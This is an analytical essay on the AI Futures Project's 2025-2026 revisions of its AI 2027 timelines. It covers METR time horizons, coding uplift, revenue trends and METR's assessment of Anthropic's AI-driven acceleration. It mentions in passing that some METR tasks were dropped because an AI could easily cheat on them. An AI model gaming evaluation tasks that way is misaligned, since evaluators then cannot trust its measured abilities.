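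The blogger corrected his post but did not accept revenue as proof that AI was as useful as its test scores implied. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue, about $60 billion, was very high for such a young technology but low for AI as powerful as the benchmarks suggested. He thought the difference was consistent with AI's uneven abilities and the difficulty of fitting it into existing businesses. Readers of the August update on AI Futures Project's blog raised a related doubt, arguing that a company can sell more AI services without getting much closer to AI that doesn't need human programmers. One of them added that competition could hold revenue down while capabilities rose. Outsiders can at least check revenue, and it answers the charge that the grade ignores practical use, but it doesn't measure how much faster AI research is going.

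### The gradings of July and August

In July, as more data came in, the authors added a preliminary figure of about 75% to the February review. In August they gave a range of 70 to 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. Under the date formula, 70% puts the AC in October 2027 and 90% in March 2027. Kokotajlo moved his own AC forecast one month earlier to account for the 75% figure.

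For the August grading, the authors dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions as out of date. They also left out the compute budget of DeepCent, the scenario's leading Chinese company, because they knew too little about the real equivalent. They estimated separately how much public models and companies' internal models speed up research, whereas in February they had graded both predictions against a single number.

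Some of the increase since February may come from dropping old predictions rather than from faster progress. The dropped benchmark predictions included one of the scenario's worst results, so removing them probably raised the average. Dropping old predictions is still reasonable, since a pace calculated over sixteen months is more informative than one calculated over four. OpenAI had also said in the meantime that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a good test of leading models, partly because some had seen the solutions in training.

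Research speed-up still had a much lower pace than most other measures, for the same reason as before. The largest error was now in public salience, or how much AI is on people's minds. The authors had relied on a survey that showed no increase, and they wondered whether they had chosen the wrong one, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. A LessWrong commenter trusted the survey more than their impression, because the authors mostly meet people who care about AI. One author agreed that outsiders with no other evidence should trust the survey more. He also thought they perhaps should have left salience out, because public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. Leaving it out would have raised the overall pace and given earlier dates.

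### An independent check

Other people began checking the predictions before the authors did. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a LessWrong post from October, found that both benchmark predictions for the summer were about a month late. AI 2027 had forecast 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% on 29 September, and a system built on GPT-5 scored 70% four days later. On SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% against the predicted 85%.

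The post's result looks much better for the scenario than the February review's, mainly because the post used different scores. It listed Claude Opus 4.1 at 80% on SWE-bench in August, while Lifland and Kokotajlo used 74.5%. The higher figures apparently come from letting a model make several parallel attempts and pick the best. On the same straight line from 72% to 85%, a score of 80% gives a pace of about 0.6 instead of 0.2. The starting score is also open to dispute. A commenter noted that the highest score on the benchmark's own website was 65.4% when AI 2027 came out. With that as the starting score, 74.5% gives a pace of nearly 0.5.

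The same commenter argued that even with parallel attempts, the score had risen by two percentage points a month, when matching the scenario required three. That is about 0.67 times the scenario's pace, almost exactly the figure the authors reached four months later. He also objected that the post compared a forecast for the original OSWorld with results on a revised version. The post's author replied that the revision had raised some models' scores and lowered others', and the commenter withdrew his claim that progress on OSWorld was obviously slower. The post's author estimated that progress that took four months in the scenario had taken five in reality. At that rate, events that AI 2027 places in January 2027 would happen around June.

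Two more reviews appeared a year after publication. *AI 2027 Tracker*, which follows 53 of the scenario's predictions, found that the risks the scenario described were arriving before the capabilities. One of the FutureSearch (2026) forecasters, who had found the scenario far-fetched in 2025, now thought many of its specific predictions were "scarily close" to reality.

Close predictions for 2025 are weak evidence about 2027. Another commenter on the October post said that even a committed sceptic of AI 2027 would probably not have expected a much larger error by then. A third, who was sceptical himself, said his expectations differ from the scenario only from the start of 2027, when OpenBrain's Agent-2 becomes able to advance AI research without people. He expected that step not to happen, and the pace of progress before it cannot show whether he is right. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed in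 February that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

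## Why the dates moved earlier in April and August 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates earlier twice in 2026. In April they mainly changed the numbers they put into the December model. In August they added two new ways of estimating how capable an Automated Coder (AC) has to be.

| Median date for the AC | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
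| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Halstead | none | none | January 2029 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists four main reasons for the April change. METR had revised its tasks, and results for three new AI models had come out. Kokotajlo and Lifland both shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, and Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought an AC needs. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

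### METR's new set of tasks

In January, METR (2026) expanded the set of tasks it uses to measure time horizons from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The tasks it removed or changed generally had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or were easy for an AI to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR then measured 14 models again.

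On the old tasks, 50% horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023, compared with every 131 days on the new ones. For the period since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. The trend became steeper because the new tasks lowered METR's estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones, not because any AI system had improved. The estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. Between those two models alone, which were released 32 months apart, horizons doubled every 172 days on the old tasks and every 151 on the new.

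METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but probably differ slightly in their mix of difficulty, because it has no rigid rule for choosing them. Switching to the better set was reasonable, but this part of the April revision corrected a measurement rather than reflecting new developments in AI. The measurement also remained weakest for long tasks, which matter most for forecasting an AC. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Its interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over twelve. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that even the expanded set was nearly saturated, with few tasks left that the best models couldn't do.

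### What the new numbers do to the date

The results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend that had begun in 2024. This was new evidence about AI progress, because a return to the slower long-run trend had also been possible. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

These figures are close to METR's rates since 2023. The old estimate of 5.5 months is about 167 days, compared with METR's 165. The new estimates are about 122 and 137 days, on either side of METR's 131. Neither man adopted the 89-day rate since 2024, which would have given much earlier dates. The data led both men to move their dates earlier, but how far they moved them depended on their judgement of how long the fastest growth would last.

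To see how much Kokotajlo's two changes matter, suppose the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026 and every doubling takes the same time.

| Horizon an AC needs | Doublings | Date at 5.5 months each | Date at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 working years | 12.0 | Late 2031 | Spring 2030 |
| 1 working year | 10.4 | Early 2031 | Late 2029 |

Together the changes move the date two years earlier. The faster doubling time accounts for two-thirds to three-quarters of the shift, depending on which change one makes first.

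Kokotajlo's actual median was earlier than any date in the table because he expected superexponential growth. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the old inputs give mid-2029 and the new ones give mid-2028, which happens to match his new median. Under that assumption, lowering the required horizon accounts for only two or three months of the shift.

The update mentions no change to Lifland's required horizon, which had been 125 working years. Reaching that from 1.5 hours takes 17.3 doublings. If every doubling takes the same time, cutting that time from 5.5 months to 4.5 makes the date 17 months earlier, which is not far from the change in his median.

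### Why Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon

Kokotajlo cut the requirement from three working years to one because of "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". Both the original figure and the new one were judgements.

Opus 4.6 had a long measured horizon, which already helped to shorten the doubling time. Also lowering the requirement because of its performance could count the same evidence twice, unless it was more useful than expected for an AI with that horizon.

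Greenblatt found signs of this for one kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes two very large software projects he ran with AI agents. He wrote one to two hours of instructions, occasionally reminded the agents to keep going, and got what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The agents could write their own tests and keep fixing whatever failed, so a bad decision rarely ruined the project. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he put the 50% horizon at around 20 times what METR's tasks suggest, but he had expected about 4 times. This was one of his main reasons for raising his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%.

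However, Greenblatt thought the horizon was two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. Much of the companies' work is hard to specify or check. Poor judgement held the agents back on this work, and their judgement was improving more slowly than their other skills. An AC has to do this work too. Greenblatt's experience therefore supports lowering the requirement for coding that is easy to check, but gives little reason to lower it for the rest.

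AI Futures Project also mentioned some looser evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The 65% pace from the February grading pointed to an AC in 2028. And some AI company researchers whom the group respected still expected automated research even sooner than the group did. The group argued that if nobody at these companies expected an AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some did was at least some evidence for it. The logic is right, but the evidence is weak, because some staff at AI companies would probably expect an early date whether or not it was coming, and these researchers were repeating a view they already held.

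### Why the authors looked for other methods

By August, AI Futures Project considered the unsettled disputes about the required horizon and superexponential growth "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method. METR's data also arrived irregularly. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR measures some models late and may skip others because its capacity is limited.

In November the writer Ramez Naam gave another reason for doubt in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He calculated that AI succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap is expected, because METR bases its times on generally skilled programmers, and an expert in a particular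 field can finish a task up to ten times as fast.

If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, raising the required horizon to match would add 20 months at Kokotajlo's rate. But Naam also found that the gap was widening, because the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If the gap keeps widening, a single adjustment to the required horizon won't be enough to convert the trend in METR's horizons into a date for an AC.

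### A forecast from coding uplift

The authors' preferred alternative was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI provides no help, so they extrapolate the gain, which is uplift minus 1. Lifland had intended the April 2025 model to use the gain in the same way, but the bug prevented this.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a simple version with three inputs. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a gain that doubles every 5 months, and an uplift of 20x for an AC. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19:

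log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months.

Counting from mid-August 2026, that ends in May 2028. The table shows what happens when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Changed input | Date of the AC |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4x | September 2027 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
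| An AC corresponds to 32x | September 2028 |

The method's main attraction is that its forecast depends least on the target. The full model's median was 32x, which the authors lowered to 20x because the model doesn't account for AI doing coding tasks less efficiently than people. Even a target of 100x would delay the AC by only a year. By contrast, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's required time horizons differ by a factor of 125, or seven doublings.

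A reader of the August update questioned whether a speed-up can show when a company could do without programmers, because if AI multiplies what people do, the product is still zero when there are no people. The December model contains a partial answer. In its simplified equations, AI that does a fraction *f* of coding tasks speeds up coding by about (1 − *f*)^(−0.75). A 2x speed-up then corresponds to AI doing 60% of the tasks, and a 20x speed-up to 98%, so a large speed-up is evidence that few tasks still need a person.

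But the last 2% may be unusually hard, and you can't see that in advance from a trend in uplift. AI Futures Project assumes that the curve for the share of tasks AI can do would level off above 100%, so it passes 100% at a definite point. The authors think it would be unrealistic for people to remain better at some coding tasks forever. They are probably right, but that doesn't settle how long the last tasks will take.

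The full model now uses today's uplift and its doubling time, instead of the time horizon, to set the effective compute needed for an automated coder (AC). Uplift grows almost exponentially at first, then faster as AI gets close to the AC level.

### Staff surveys and controlled measurement

Kokotajlo's starting value of 2x was a compromise between estimates that differed widely. METR's second developer trial had found uplifts of about 1.04x and 1.2x for its two groups, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound. The average in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff was 4x. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for all labour in AI research, which suggests a higher figure for coding alone.

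The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for larger gains within METR's data. TFD estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25% for the developer who seemed to benefit most. These are all far below 2x, but people who refused to take part could still have had a speed-up that large, and the data are older than Kokotajlo's August 2026 figure. An uplift of 2x in August 2026, with the gain above 1x doubling every 5 months, implies an uplift of 1.25x in October 2025, while METR's trial was running. Kokotajlo's numbers are therefore only slightly above what METR measured for its original developers at that time.

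The doubling time has weaker support, from two surveys at Anthropic. Staff using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 reported a median uplift of 1.25x, and staff using Mythos Preview seven months later reported an average of 4x. The gain above 1x grew from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one roughly every 2 months. But Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its date, so the estimate uses the later date on which Anthropic's long-run trend would have produced such a model. This gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

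The AI Futures Project acknowledged that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argued that this affects the doubling time only if the bias has been growing. That is true if people exaggerate the gain by the same proportion each time, but not if the error is roughly constant in size, because it would then inflate the small first gain proportionally more than later ones. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's help by enough to account for a reported uplift of 1.25x, and if the true first gain was zero, no doubling time can be calculated from it.

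The surveys also had different respondents. The first covered staff chosen for being among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, and the authors compared its median with the later survey's geometric mean. If the true gain in September 2025 was 0.5 instead of 0.25, the adjusted doubling time would be nearly 5 months. Kokotajlo reached the same figure differently, by partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt that uplift was growing more slowly than the surveys suggested.

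### What Anthropic's code output implies

Another estimate avoids asking people how productive they feel. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) worked out what this would mean for a researcher's total output. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic production function gives

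researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

The uplift changes little if coding and other research work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 over the range Kwa considered most relevant. If other work is the bottleneck, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must make each hour of coding much more productive to raise output eightfold. A smaller hourly speed-up is enough if code can replace other work, because researchers then spend more time coding. The uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code much more than important code.

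But lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. In METR's first trial, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for that lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2x. Researchers may also be writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a tool that diagrams a project's tasks, or coding more because it has become more fun. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5x, and he noted that others at METR disagreed.

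Kwa's figure covers all of a researcher's work, so the uplift on coding alone should be higher, which suggests that Kokotajlo's 2x was low for Anthropic. The growth rate is less clear, because a doubling time calculated over such a short period depends heavily on when a strong model came out. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. Applying Kwa's formula to each figure gives uplifts of about 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8. On average the gain doubled every 3.6 months, close to the surveys' rate, but most of the increase came between the first two figures, when Mythos Preview arrived.

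The pace of AI progress depends on chips as well as researchers, so Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Greenblatt for converting researcher uplift into an overall speed-up. With compute held constant, the speed-up is researcher uplift to the power of 0.55, so an uplift of 2.5 makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its pace, but it fits the August model badly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) later pointed out in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even in Kokotajlo's version, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November was less than 4%.

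### Revenue as a sign of capability

The third method relates the leading AI developer's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the score was rising by about 15 points a year. AI Futures Project extended this relationship and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an AC.

Revenue is easy to count, but using it has the same main difficulty as the time-horizon method, because nobody knows what the target should be. The authors expected revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. At those rates, a revenue target ten times too high or too low would shift the date by 14 to 17 months.

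The historical fit is also less informative than it looks. Revenue and the index rose together, but a quantity that grows exponentially will line up well with one that rises steadily even if neither causes the other. The authors named other things that raise revenue, such as using more of a company's chips to serve customers or earning higher margins on each sale, and made a rough allowance for them by assuming slower growth. Revenue is therefore a weak basis for dating the AC, though it is a useful check on whether customers find AI valuable.

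The authors gave uplift the most weight because it had a clearer target than the other methods and its growth seemed closer to exponential than the growth of time horizons. They considered time horizons easier to measure than uplift and a more direct sign of coding ability than revenue.

### How independent the three methods were

All three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the authors. Kokotajlo had guessed the parameters without working out the results in his head. He was struck that the methods agreed "independently" and took this as some reason for more confidence. But the authors admitted they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift parameters.

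The three methods are less independent than they look because each one estimates only how capable an AC has to be. The same forecasting model then calculates when AI will reach that level, using the same projections of chips, staff and research progress. If compute grows more slowly than the authors expect, all three dates will be too early. The evidence also overlaps, since one strong AI model such as Mythos Preview can raise horizons, uplift and revenue at once.

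Defensible input values for the simple uplift model also give dates ranging from 2027 to 2030. When one person picks the values for all three methods, similar results may show only that his beliefs are consistent with each other. That check is still useful, because a large disagreement would have revealed a mistake. A stronger test would have different people choose the inputs for each method without knowing the others' results.

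Kokotajlo thought the pace of progress relative to the AI 2027 scenario agreed with the other evidence. It pointed to mid-2027 if events moved at 75% of the scenario's speed and early 2028 at 60%. But that pace is based partly on the authors' own estimates of how much AI speeds up research, along with revenue and time horizons, so it reuses much of that evidence.

### The August forecasts

| Date of the AC | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
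|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes these dates as only slightly earlier than before. That fits Lifland, whose median moved by about half a year. Kokotajlo's median moved by a similar amount, but that was a much larger share of the time he thought was left. His median is also six months earlier than the date from his simple uplift calculation, probably because the full model lets progress accelerate as the AC approaches. He adopted the full model's date, apart from the one-month adjustment for the scenario's pace, and narrowed his range slightly because the methods agreed.

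Halstead, forecasting for the first time, instead lowered his model's probabilities. The model gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he thought this was too confident and chose 60% and 80%. He suggested that AI's honesty and reliability might improve more slowly than its technical skill and eventually hold back uplift. He also saw reasons for earlier dates. The model's investment data were from December, and unpublished tests by P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

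Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were about two years apart, as in April. Lifland again put his date later than the model's, for the same reasons as in December. Kokotajlo knew of no argument strong enough to move him far from the model's date.

### Retraining, and progress "as fast as is technically feasible"

The August model also added a delay between discovering a better way to build AI and benefiting from it. In the December version, such a discovery improved the AI at once, but a company usually has to train a new model first. If training takes three months, for example, the AI doing the research was always built with methods at least three months old, however quickly new ideas arrive. AI Futures Project found that this delay made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The change came out of its work on AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario in which governments slow AI down,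 and it lets the model estimate the effects of limits on compute.

Other changes pushed the takeoff forecasts in the opposite direction. Because of the P-Zero results, Lifland raised his estimates of how quickly AI's research taste improves and how far the best researchers are ahead of the median researcher. Halstead made his takeoffs faster in some simulations to allow for AI improving chips and factories. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of them, in case the model left out other steps that can't be rushed.

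The authors also corrected an assumption that affected the date of the AC. The model had treated today's progress as if people alone were producing it. As AI's contribution grew, this overstated how far time horizons rise for a given increase in effective compute, which made the dates too early.

In August, AI Futures Project also began to assume in every forecast that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. The authors considered this more informative than mixing a forecast of technology with a guess about politics. Their earlier supplements had implied that they allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention. In practice they hadn't thought much about such slowdowns, and some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none.

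The new condition makes the authors' forecasts easier to compare with each other but harder to compare with their earlier ones, because nobody can say how much of a slowdown each earlier date allowed for. It also makes the forecasts harder to check. If governments restrict training and there is still no AC in 2030, deciding whether Lifland's median of January 2030 was too early would require an estimate of how fast AI would have improved without the restrictions.

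## The return to 2027 in November 2026

In August 2026, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, gave a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, all the authors forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027. Their main reason was an assessment of Anthropic that METR had published five days earlier. METR concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research.

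### What METR found at Anthropic

Until then, outsiders had to judge AI's effect on AI research from small trials, staff surveys and whatever figures the companies released. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data instead. According to a German translation of their report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, they saw test scores for unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, the compute used in each, and forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed staff.

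METR's main conclusion was that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The best public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Some of that progress came from unreleased models. METR had data on three of them, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had already reported a 1.7x acceleration when it released Haiku 5.5. METR's 1.9x figure is higher because it includes the newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto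 freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a summary for 80,000 Hours from the start of December, says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

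Progress sped up at around the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help, which fits that explanation. One researcher told METR that his colleagues were finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Staff said that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

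### How well the evidence supports a doubling

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Even with all the evidence, researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that revealing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to test the 80% figure, on which the AI 2027 team relied heavily.

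METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

The philosopher Toby Ord thought the test scores could support a smaller number. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors did, and bigger runs often bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that, Ord found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left in. Rodriguez adds that METR almost always got a figure near two when it repeated its analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some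 models left out. These checks make a fluke less likely, but most use the same models and the same kind of test.

Anthropic's models may also have been improving unusually slowly before the acceleration. If, for example, they used to gain 10 points a year on an index and now gain 20, their rate has doubled. But if 14 points a year would have been normal for a leading company, the new rate is only about 1.4 times the normal one. METR raised this possibility, and the acceleration looks smaller when Anthropic is compared with its competitors instead of its own past. Anthropic could have been catching up, or its models could have been less closely tuned to the tests.

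The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. It can also understate how much progress has sped up. AI's improvement on mathematics tests had not accelerated much, even though AI had begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

The weakest evidence came from informal polls on the company's Slack, which employees answered by clicking on emoji. Employees using the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR called the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

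### How twice as fast became 1.7x

Lifland and colleagues were interested in AI-attributable acceleration, which is how much faster AI progress runs because AI helps to make it. They estimated that METR's report implied a figure of 1.7x. Speed-ups multiply, so 80% of a doubling is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

Taking 80% of the extra speed instead gives 1.8 if progress has doubled, or 1.72 if one uses the index's 1.9x. The choice of method therefore matters little. The two inputs matter much more, as the table shows. (Anthropic's 1.7x for Haiku 5.5 is a different quantity, since it covers acceleration from every cause.)

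| Total acceleration | Share due to AI | AI-attributable acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2x, METR's central estimate | 80% | 1.74x |
| 2x | 50% | 1.41x |
| 1.4x, Ord's reading of the scores | 80% | 1.31x |
| 1.3x, near the low end for METR | 80% | 1.23x |
| 3x, near the high end for METR | 80% | 2.41x |

Saying that AI progress is 1.7 times as fast is a much stronger claim than saying that staff are 1.7 times as productive. Part of AI progress comes from adding chips, and METR found that training compute was growing no faster than before, so the whole acceleration has to come from better methods. If chips normally contribute half of all progress, methods must improve 2.4 times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7. Staff also need chips to test their ideas, so they would have to be more than 2.4 times as productive to improve methods that quickly.

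Greenblatt had estimated this difference in April, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He thought staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress, and that the AI Futures Model would require about eight times. If the pace of progress is a fixed power of staff speed, staff would have to work about 3.4 times as fast to speed up progress 1.7x on Greenblatt's estimate, and about 4.9 times as fast on the model's. If staff were only 1.7 times as fast, progress would be about 1.2 or 1.3 times as fast.

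### Why that is five months ahead of the scenario

To compare this with AI 2027, Lifland and colleagues looked for when AI speeds up progress by the same amount in the scenario. They concluded that reality was five months ahead of the scenario, which would put the scenario's 1.7x speedup in about April 2027, shortly after OpenBrain obtains its superhuman coder (SC).

This reversed one of the scenario's worst grades. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had estimated that AI's speed-up of software research was growing at 0.17 times the predicted pace. On the new estimate, AI took 19 months from April 2025 to produce an acceleration that takes 24 months in the story, or about 1.26 times the predicted pace. The two gradings measure slightly different things, but the change came mostly from replacing an educated guess with METR's assessment.

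Reality is five months ahead of the scenario on this measure, but AI's capabilities may not be. By April 2027 in the scenario, AI does all of OpenBrain's coding, whereas METR found that Anthropic's AI was still mainly an assistant. Either partly capable AI speeds up research more than AI 2027 assumed, or METR's estimate is too high. The size of the lead is also as uncertain as the 1.7x figure. If AI had sped up progress by only 1.3x, reality would be much closer to the scenario's schedule or behind it.

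### The methods and their dates

The authors published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors. They doubted that any error would change the main conclusions, partly because several methods gave similar dates.

| Method | Date of the SAR | What the method extends or assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 | Keeps only simulations that match METR's estimate |
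| Research taste | July or September 2027 | Progress continues at its recent pace |
| Uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | Each gain in capability speeds up research by more than the last |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Feedback from better software is strong enough without more chips |
| Automation levels | Late 2027 | Anthropic's ratings of how much research AI does |
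| Labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff members' estimates of their own speed-up |

The simplest use of METR's result is to extrapolate **research taste**, the skill of choosing experiments. The authors calculated when AI would reach the level an SAR needs if progress continued at its recent rate, without accelerating further. The two dates differ because only one allows for uncertainty in the other inputs.

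Kokotajlo's August forecast put his median for the SAR about 26 months after November 2026. If progress goes twice as fast, those 26 months of progress take 13, which moves the median to December 2027. This calculation somewhat exaggerates the change, because his forecast already included some acceleration, but it shows why the authors' dates moved so far even without an assumption that AI would speed up research further.

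**Labour uplift.** The latest date comes from extrapolating staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. The average estimate was 4x in the April survey of Anthropic staff and about 12x in the October polls, so the gain over working without AI rose from 3 to 11. That gain doubled about every 3.2 months, whereas Kokotajlo had assumed in August a doubling time of 5 months for coding. The 3.2-month figure is only a rough guide, because the survey and the polls asked different people in different ways. Lifland and colleagues thought that the self-reports might be too optimistic, but that assuming steady exponential growth might be too cautious.

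**Automation levels.** Anthropic rates its research tasks by how much of the work AI does. Claude led almost none of them in early 2026 and about a quarter by August, under human supervision. The forecast depends on how one extrapolates these ratings. If the share was 1% in February and 25% in August, a straight line reaches 100% around March 2028, while an S-shaped curve, the usual pattern when a technology spreads, reaches 99% around June 2027. The authors' date of late 2027 lies between them. An SAR must also do more than lead tasks under supervision, because a company would have to prefer it to the best human researchers.

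**Uplift per index point.** The authors think a one-point rise on the capabilities index must now speed up research by a larger factor than it used to, and they assumed this factor would keep growing at a steady rate. If the staff's estimates are accurate, the SAR arrives in December 2027. If AI contributed nothing meaningful a year earlier, the trend is steeper and the SAR arrives in July 2027.

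In researcher Tom Davidson's toy model, superintelligence arrives in around a year if there is a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster even if its developer gets no more chips. An SAR would have to come first, so the authors placed the SAR in 2027. Whether the feedback will be this strong is one of the main points in dispute, and the model gives no reason to believe that it will be.

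### What filtering the model does

The authors calculated the earliest date using the AI Futures Model with its August settings unchanged, but they kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026. The median SAR date in those simulations was February 2027, three months after the post.

This date is earlier than the one from research taste because the full model lets each improvement in AI speed up the next, and because the remaining simulations tend to start with more capable AI. In the median one, AI was already as good as a median researcher at choosing experiments by September 2026.

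The authors then added a second condition, an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026. This moved the dates later, because most of the simulations that reached 1.7x in November had been accelerating even more steeply. Going from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is still fast, since the gain over 1x more than triples, doubling about every 3.3 months.

The filter treats METR's estimate as if it were a reliable measurement. A forecaster who had really believed the August model should have been more suspicious. Suppose there was a 4% chance beforehand that the acceleration would be this large. Suppose also that METR had a 50% chance of reporting such a result if it was true and a 10% chance if it wasn't. The probability that the result is true is then

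(0.04 × 0.5) / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 17%.

These numbers are invented, and the authors had good reason to trust METR's months of work more than their model's 4%. But anyone who distrusts the model's probabilities should also be cautious about the few simulations that happened to match. Those simulations may have reached 1.7x for the wrong reasons, which would make them a poor guide to what comes next. February 2027 is therefore the weakest of the early dates, while the research taste calculation needs fewer assumptions and still gives 2027.

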